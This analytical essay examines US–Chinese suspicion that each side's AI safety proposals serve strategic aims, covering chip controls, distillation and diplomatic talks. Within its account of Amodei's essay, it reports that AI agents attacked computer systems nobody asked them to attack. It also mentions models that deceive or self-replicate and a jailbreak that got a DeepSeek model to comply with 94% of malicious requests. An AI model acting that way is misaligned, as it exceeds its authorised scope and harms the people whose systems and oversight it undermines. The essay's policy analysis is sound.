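# US and Chinese suspicion that the other side's AI safety proposals serve strategic aims

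## What each side means by AI safety, and how a motive can be tested

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments say they want to prevent AI from causing serious harm. But officials and scholars in each country are suspicious of the other side's safety proposals, and question whether the other government is really worried about the danger or is using it to serve strategic aims.

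Chinese critics say that American warnings about AI give the United States a respectable reason to hold China back. They point above all to US limits on the sale of advanced chips. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and maliciously suppressing China's chip and AI industry. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes more calmly that people in China widely see the American language of security as cover for an intent to contain the country's development.

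Western critics say that China uses the language of safety to gain influence over global rules and to make censorship look like protection from harm. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported on its website, The Strategist, that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, as a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system.

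The US and China could each be right that the other's AI safety proposals serve strategic aims, but that wouldn't show how dangerous AI is. A person can believe both that the danger is grave and that the two governments exploit it.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In the broadest sense, AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems. Washington and Beijing differ over what counts as harm.

American policy debate usually focuses on two kinds of AI risk. One is misuse, where a person or a state uses an AI system to do damage. The other is loss of control, where a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it. Either could cause harm on a mass scale, which policy writers call catastrophic risk. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries. On misuse, they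 quote four US senators, who cited experts' belief that advanced AI could one day help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. On loss of control, they quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told a Senate committee that loss of control could emerge within a few years if someone gives a system a goal that implies preserving itself. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection shows that the concern exists in both countries but not how common it is in either.

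American official vocabulary has since changed. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by autumn 2026 the Trump administration was calling all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers normally keep for systems well beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi Jinping had agreed to the term.

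Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), who teaches cyber science at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two, starting from engineering standards. In those standards, safety means freedom from intolerable risk of harm, and security means protection against attack, abuse and unauthorised access. As a rule of thumb, safety concerns the damage a system does to its surroundings, and security the damage its surroundings do to it. A driverless car has a safety problem if it misreads the road because its sensors are not good enough, and a security problem if an attacker can take it over remotely. A Chinese engineer can write both down as *anquan* risks, and a reviewer may then check for one and forget the other. Zhao claims only that Chinese researchers lack a stable word for the difference, not that they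 fail to see it, and proposes *anbao* (安保) for security.

In politics, the word is broader still. Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, notes that *anquan* can also mean "stable", and that this overlap affects how people in China understand security. Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms, explains state security (国家安全) as consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. The term covers political security, social stability and information security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore be worried about a model that escapes its operators' control, a chatbot that criticises the Party, or both.

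A single Chinese document can cover both dangerous model capabilities and political content. In 2024 TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. The same requirements, which Wasil and Durgin quote, list content that incites the subversion of state power or harms the nation's image among the main risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that the standards that followed in March 2025 put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks.

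Because of this, a foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in the English version of a Chinese plan may mistake a duty to censor for a precaution against catastrophe, while one who knows about the censorship may dismiss a real precaution. The two governments share some wording, since both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which names risks from "intentional misuse" and from "unintended issues of control". But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in unofficial exchanges, reports that in conversation Chinese experts dwell on existing matters such as US chip restrictions, the filing of models with regulators and content compliance. The American experts mostly want to discuss catastrophic risk and frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of the day.

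### Chips, controls and talks

Chips come up in almost every argument between the US and China about AI because training and running a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Each answer from the finished model takes more calculation. Specialised chips do this work in parallel, and developers usually call the processing power they supply "compute". A developer short of compute has to train smaller models or wait longer, and can serve fewer customers.

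An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a listed item to certain countries or customers. The government can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for chips. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A control can also depend on how the buyer uses the item. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's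 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can try it too and needs only access to the answers, which chip export controls don't block.

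Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. They include the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the US–China AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to hold, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders, and Track 2 talks involve only outsiders, typically academics and retired officials. Track 2 participants can make far-reaching proposals because they bind nobody. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading Chinese and Western scientists meet, participants recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. This recommendation shows what some eminent scientists believe but gives little evidence of what either government would accept.

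### Main events, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department issues its first broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: Xi proposes a Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: The United States, China and 27 others sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
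- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends chip licensing to most of the world. In May, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) recounts, BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- July 2025: China announces a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposes WAICO.
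- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries found WAICO in Shanghai.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington to open the US–China AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.
- 16 November 2026: BIS releases a rule that extends chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that humans will always take part in military decisions involving AI.

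### Pretext and mixed motive

A government can gain from warning of a danger and still believe the warning, though its critics tend to treat the gain as proof of a pretext. A finance ministry likes the revenue from a tobacco tax, for example, but this does not show that the health ministry is lying about cancer. A warning is a pretext if the government would behave in just the same way without believing in the danger. If the motive is mixed, both the fear and the advantage influence what the government does, and it would change at least part of its behavior if it lost the fear.

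The wording of a safety proposal rarely shows whether its motive is fear of AI or strategic advantage. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development in an essay. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China and that the United States should keep its chip restrictions to stay ahead. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay in essence a "Cold War playbook". Someone who was afraid of AI could have written it, and so could someone who mainly wanted to protect an American lead. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, published an essay the same weekend whose motive is no easier to judge. He warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten critical information infrastructure and ideological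 security. Many American officials would agree about infrastructure but would not raise ideological security.

So it is more useful to ask whether a government would act on the risk even if doing so weakened its own position. Evidence can bear on conduct in a way that it cannot bear on private belief, and a government with mixed motives can still pass this test. The answer is also close to what each side needs to know about the other. Xiao argues that the difficulty lies less in whether the two countries understand the risks than in whether each trusts the other to act with restraint.

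### Cheap statements and costly signals

A small calculation shows that statements and actions differ greatly in how much evidence they provide on that question. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real government.

Suppose that 100 of 200 governments are concerned about AI risk, meaning they would act on it even if doing so weakened their own position, and the other 100 are indifferent and would not. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these governments should put the chance that it is concerned at 50%. Now suppose 95 of the concerned governments make a public statement about the dangers of AI, and 90 of the indifferent ones do the same because the statement is easy to make and sounds responsible. Of the 185 governments that make the statement, 95 are concerned, so hearing one of them make it should raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to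 about 51%.

A costly step works differently. Say that 40 of the concerned governments take it and only 5 of the indifferent ones. A government that takes the step belongs to a group of 45, of whom 40 are concerned, and the estimate rises to about 89%. In general:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of concerned governments that act this way ÷ share of indifferent governments that act this way)

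The ratio is about 1.06 for the statement and 8 for the step. A deeply suspicious observer who starts with a 10% estimate that the government is concerned therefore stays at about 10% after the statement but rises to about 47% after the step. Inaction is weaker evidence, because sixty of the concerned governments have not taken the step either. If a government holds back, an estimate of 50% falls to about 39%, which is not enough to show that its concern is fake.

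An expensive step is informative only if an indifferent government would seldom take it. Limits on chip sales cost American companies revenue, but a government that cared only about rivalry with China might impose them anyway. Content rules burden Chinese developers, but a government that cared only about political control would want them too. If 35 of the hundred indifferent governments would take a given step, rather than 5, the observer's estimate rises only from 50% to 53%. Much of the dispute between the two countries is about how many indifferent governments would take such steps, since each side thinks the other would have done the same things without any fear of AI.

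CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its word. Under this definition, a statement alone can be a costly signal. A government that promises an attentive public that it will test its models will lose reputation if it does not, which CSET calls tying hands. The sender incurs sunk costs at the start, for example by building test facilities. Instalment costs come later and continue over time, as with ongoing verification of AI systems or tools that account for chip use in data centres. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. CSET's example is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

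CSET also warns that signals are noisy and that simultaneous signals may contradict each other. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An official in Beijing trying to judge American intentions had to decide how much weight to give the agreement and how much to give the remark.

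## The Chinese case that American warnings of AI catastrophe serve containment

Chinese critics use "containment" to mean a US policy whose aim is to hold back China's development, whatever reason Washington gives for a particular measure. The strong form of their charge about AI warnings is that Americans made up the catastrophe to justify keeping China down. The weak form is that the danger may be real, but Americans use it against China anyway. A Chinese official who accepted the strong claim could ignore the warnings. One who accepted the weak claim would still have to deal with the danger, and would also want to know what China would give up under each American proposal.

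### The exchange over "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Two Chinese ministries and Chinese state media replied within days to an essay that Anthropic's head published on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI systems had begun to help build their own successors. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He was also concerned because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

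Amodei proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei combined this plan with requests about China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad over the internet. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".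 Distillation takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, so, as Amodei argued in a blog post that NDTV quotes, it lets China build better models than its number of chips would ordinarily allow.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's belief that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Chinese critics usually have to infer this aim from American policy, but Amodei stated it openly in an essay about safety.

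Global Times published an editorial the next day. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes its main claim, that Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. According to ABC Color's Spanish-language report *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial complained that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate with Beijing afterwards. The editorial objected to the ban on chips and chipmaking machines, the crackdown on distillation, and tighter security at AI companies against theft of model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned.

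The objection to tighter security is the weakest of the three. A company that feared criminals or terrorists would guard its weights the same way, and China loses nothing it had a right to. The complaint about sequence is much stronger, because the restrictions would hurt China immediately while the coordination might never happen. The same editorial warned that excluding China would raise the risk of loss of control in AI development worldwide, which implies that the risk is real.

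On Monday 14 September a Reuters journalist asked the foreign ministry about the essay's call to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger US national security. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times as *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*. Where that report has "fearmongering", the Chinese text in Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) ("On AI risk, China responds again") is closer to "spreading various threat narratives", and the English version in Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* has "spreading threat narratives". "Fearmongering" sounds like a dismissal of AI risk in general, but "threat narratives" could just as well refer to the claim about China.

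Guo's answer the following day supports that second reading. Bloomberg asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. In Guancha's account, Guo did not assess that risk but said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly safeguards against loss of control have to follow. He cited version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He added that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel.

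Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI", and remarks that the ministry treated an executive's blog post like White House policy. The Associated Press report in The Korea Times says the ministry was responding to an advisory from the previous week, in which the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. According to that report, the ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. In both accounts, the ministry complains about market power and does not address whether AI is dangerous.

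Chen Yixin, whose essay appeared on the same Saturday as Amodei's, heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Citing technologies from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now rapidly find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks. The Korea Times also reports that he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. He wanted China to speed up building its system for managing AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

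Chen evidently thought American accounts of what these models can do were more than marketing, at least when it came to hacking. He and Amodei agreed that the technology was dangerous, and each worried most about the other country having it.

### State media and scholars

State media go further than the ministries. Global Times followed its editorial with a long report on the essay. According to the report, Amodei described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The full sentence, which the Associated Press quoted, calls China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The shortened quotation reads as if Amodei had ranked China ahead of every other country, when he had ranked it first only among autocracies.

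Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) took its title from Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called China the "supervillain" of global AI at an event on export controls. The newspaper's reporters concluded that some American politicians have deeply politicised AI. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that Washington could also use safety talks for containment. For example, American negotiators could propose a freeze on new models that left the United States permanently ahead.

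Scholars make a broader argument that hardly depends on AI warnings. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("The 'warization' strategy in US technology competition with China"), argue that since 2017, under presidents of both parties, Washington has increasingly treated technology policy towards China like a war. They list export controls, investment reviews, limits on scientific exchange and technology alliances, and sort American methods into attrition, denial, punishment and risk, categories borrowed from military strategy. They attribute the shift to American panic about losing hegemony as the gap between the two countries shrinks.

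Cai, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, returned to the subject in an interview. The introduction to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) dates the campaign to the first Trump administration, which put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need special licences to buy American goods. It then describes the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tight controls on a few technologies, and mentions reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese AI models outright.

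The Huawei listing came in 2019, years before American officials spoke much about AI catastrophe. The warnings therefore can't have been the original reason for restricting Chinese technology, which makes it easier to believe that they serve an older policy. But the United States restricted Chinese technology for years without the warnings, so the policy may not depend on them now. In that case, China would gain few chips even if the warnings stopped.

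Chinese commentary treats distillation in a similar way. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as a widely accepted industry technique that American laboratories now call theft of intellectual property and even a threat to national security. The technique is ordinary, but the American laboratories object to its use at large scale and without permission. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who gave evidence to a Senate committee in April 2026, summarised the most detailed allegation, which is that Anthropic had detected three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation (Toner, 2026). She said the goal was to train models that would compete directly with the American companies' products. The American companies therefore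 have a commercial reason to object, whether or not they fear a catastrophe.

### Caution and chip bans from the same people

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms and technology, told Global Times that Amodei's position was contradictory. Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he advocates restrictions meant to slow China and widen the American lead. Xiang reasons that if a reckless AI project anywhere threatens everyone, antagonising the country whose restraint matters most makes little sense.

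Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who wrote about distrust between the two countries, gave the same newspaper a commercial explanation. Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, compete with Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance, and she thinks Amodei wants to limit Chinese companies' access to American models to protect his company's advantage. Some Americans are suspicious of the essay too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest.

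The contradiction disappears if a country can safely slow down only when no rival is close behind, a premise that Amodei holds and his Chinese critics reject. The Straits Times reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down as well. Chips are also one of the few inputs to AI that a government can withhold. Someone who feared the technology would want any developer he could not inspect to have less compute, and an American has little prospect of inspecting a developer in Beijing.

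Amodei's treatment of his own industry counts against the idea that he invented the danger. His main example was a failure by an American company, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators and would set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. These rules would burden Anthropic, but they might burden smaller competitors more, so the proposal doesn't fully answer the suspicion that his motives are commercial.

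They do even less to answer the complaint about sequence. In the same sequel, Amodei wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the new channel for reporting AI incidents but did not offer to relax any control in return for Chinese restraint. A Chinese official could therefore accept Amodei's account of the danger and still conclude that his plan would have China slow down and accept a permanent disadvantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in The Korea Times, says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts its access to compute.

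It is also uncertain how much a slowdown requires new restrictions on China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Slower American progress would give them less to copy, so the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead, even without an agreement with China. This weakens the case for more restrictions in the name of safety. But the estimate depends partly on China being short of chips, and the existing controls are meant to keep it short.

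### Light regulation at home

Chinese critics argue that if Washington feared the models that American warnings are about, it would start by regulating American companies. Those companies build most of the models, and Washington can regulate them without anyone's consent. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of US–China AI competition in the Trump 2.0 period"), describe American policy as minimal regulation at home and a growing system of sanctions abroad. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), cite a textual study that found American AI strategy had become more confrontational and less concerned with governance in Trump's second term.

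American officials have supplied good evidence for this argument. Science and Technology Daily cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in July 2026 that China overtaking the United States was the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety and job losses. In January 2025 Trump revoked an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued that companies and national security figures use the "race" with China to resist regulation of large technology firms, such as competition and data privacy rules.

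American developers do face some rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Federal law makes it a crime to break into computers or develop biological weapons, with or without AI, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about safety. In September 2026, the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord that, according to Amodei, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators.

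These measures give the United States some domestic oversight of AI, but they are much less strict than its rules on China. SB 53 mostly compels disclosure and doesn't limit what a company may build. The criminal law usually applies after the harm. The accord is voluntary. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An American company can train a larger model without federal permission, while a Chinese company needs a US licence for the chips to do the same.

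The argument holds for the Trump administration, whose conduct is hard to explain by fear of AI. It is weaker for the people who issue the warnings, since Amodei and others have asked for binding rules on their own industry and have mostly not got them. Trump's conduct is also evidence against the idea that Washington uses the warnings as a pretext. A government looking for a pretext would play up the danger of catastrophe, but Trump plays it down and says openly that he wants to win. As NDTV observes, he and Amodei disagree about slowing AI but agree about keeping China behind. To Beijing, the American government appears to have accepted the safety advocates' proposals for restraining China and rejected most of those for restraining Americans.

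### Guardrails when the lead is small

In another version of the charge, Washington seeks guardrails when its lead over China is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. A government that feared the technology itself would want guardrails no matter who was ahead.

Events in 2026 fit the claim about small leads. NDTV reports that China had by then continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions, and in September Trump agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Earlier events fit less well. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company had now joined them. The American lead was therefore probably larger in 2024, when the Biden administration held the Geneva talks and agreed with Xi that humans should control nuclear decisions. American pressure also continued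 after the lead had shrunk. In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to rented computing power.

Even if American calls for guardrails increased exactly as Chinese models caught up, the motive would be hard to determine. AI systems everywhere became more capable and more dangerous during the same years, so a sincerely worried government would also have asked for more guardrails. The timing would distinguish strategy from sincere worry only if the American lead grew again while the technology kept advancing, and Washington then lost interest in talks.

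### The safety institutes' meeting of November 2024

In November 2024 the US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. These government bodies test AI models and develop ways to measure their dangers. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, although Britain had invited it to the Bletchley summit a year earlier.

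Chinese critics see this exclusion as a reason to distrust American appeals to a common danger. They argue that a network meant to prevent catastrophe would need China, which has the second most capable AI industry, far more than it needed Australia or Kenya, whose companies build no frontier models. By admitting only friendly governments, Washington could also let them decide how the world tests AI without giving China a say.

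One defence is that China had no safety institute to send. Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025. But Australia joined as a founding member and did not announce an institute until November 2025, so the lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation.

A better defence of excluding China is that a rival could use what the testers learn. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, they have to work out how to get that help from it. The United States was also dealing with China separately, and Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in the same month. A government that feared AI but distrusted Beijing could well have kept China out of technical testing and talked to it about crises instead. But the exclusion is weak evidence of Washington's motive, because a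 government that only wanted to build a bloc would have done the same.

### Concern and suspicion together

Among the Chinese participants in the September exchange, Liu Shaoshan came closest to the strong claim that the risk is invented. Liu directs research on robots and other physical AI systems at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei. He told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is, because a company whose product will supposedly decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. That status gives it more political influence, makes it harder for competitors to enter the market and raises its valuation. Liu accused the companies of exaggerating the danger, but he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

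The incentive he describes is real, as Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing when Amodei published the essay. But it would exist whether the danger was large or small, so it is a reason to check the companies' claims but doesn't show that they are false. The companies also have incentives to play down the danger, because customers and investors may avoid a firm that admits its own systems have misbehaved, and frightened legislators may regulate it.

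Most of the other Chinese statements support only the weak claim that Americans use a real risk for strategic ends. Guo criticised threat narratives one day and spoke of preventing loss of control the next. Chen accused the United States of using AI to hold others back, but he also treated American models as a serious danger to China's infrastructure. His ministry also has its own reasons to stress foreign threats.

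Lu and Cai describe American policy as sanctions and deregulation, but they still see considerable room for the two countries to work together on AI safety governance, international standards and stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. They therefore recommend that the two governments manage their competition in basic research, collaborate more closely in research on AI risks, look for complementary strengths in civilian uses, and concentrate on controlling crises in security.

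## The American case that staying ahead of China makes AI safer

Many Americans openly connect AI safety with denying chips to China, though the charge of pretext implies that they hide the connection. Their case, the lead argument, is that AI will be safer if the United States stays well ahead of China. If a Chinese rival is close behind, American companies will cut testing to release models sooner, while a clear lead would give them time for caution. Chips are the main input to AI that Washington can deny to China, so chip controls give companies more time to make AI safer. People who accept this argument don't need safety as a pretext for holding back Chinese AI, because they see holding it back as part of safety policy.

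### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest version of the argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published on 14 May. In its first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, disrupts unauthorised distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, Washington does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

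Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers are already less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

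This evidence suggests that the most capable models are safer under American control, which would be a reason to want an American lead even if nobody were racing. It doesn't show that close competition made the Chinese developers careless.

The claim about chips is better supported. Anthropic accepts that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, none of which Washington can take away. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House official who now works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Chinese executives whom Anthropic cites also call the shortage of compute a chief constraint. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts much of the argument for staying ahead but agrees about chips, writing in *Why the US May Never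 Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips but can't compensate for the advanced ones it lacks.

### Negotiating from ahead

On the day Anthropic published its paper, Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance". Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent also said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. The news site Domino Theory quotes him as doubting that the two countries "would be having the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us".

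Bessent was talking about bargaining power, and he did not say American companies would use the lead to test more. In the same interview, he said he did not want to "stifle innovation". Washington was also not consistently denying chips to China. Reuters reported during the summit that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, although Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals.

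Chris McGuire makes the case for bargaining power in more detail. He led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His pre-summit article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. At the Geneva talks of 2024, he writes, American experts described shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He would therefore limit any dialogue to safety and keep export controls off the agenda. He also wants a "maximum pressure" campaign to stop China from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, or making its own with American tools.

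McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind and thought that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound risk to their security and would negotiate to get even modest limits on it. He thinks they would probably keep their word, because better American models would help Washington catch and punish cheating. He rejects loosening the controls in the hope that China behaves well, and he also rejects waiting for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities.

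McGuire's own historical example is better evidence that disaster leads to agreements than that pressure does. He notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and then signed two agreements within nine months. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union before the crisis, but this had not produced an agreement. McGuire also believes that fear of falling further behind already drives China's AI policy. It isn't obvious that more of this fear would make Beijing cautious, since it could equally make Beijing hurry.

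### How much delay a lead can pay for

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep advancing at the normal American pace. If the Americans stop work for five months, their lead shrinks to three. If they stop for eight, the Chinese catch up. To stay ahead, the Americans therefore have to keep their total safety delays, across all models, under eight months. Three months of extra testing on each of three successive models would add up to nine months of delay, if work on the next model waits for the tests.

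Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually. At half speed, the Americans lose half a month of lead every month and keep some of it for just under 16 months. In general, if 1 stands for the normal American pace:

lead after some months = lead at the start + (American pace − Chinese pace) × number of months

During a complete pause the American pace is zero, so the time until the lead runs out is the starting lead divided by the Chinese pace. The table gives this time in months for McGuire's three figures, using illustrative Chinese paces.

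| Lead at the start | China at half the normal pace | China at the normal pace | China 25% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 18 months | 36 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 24 months | 48 | 24 | 19.2 |

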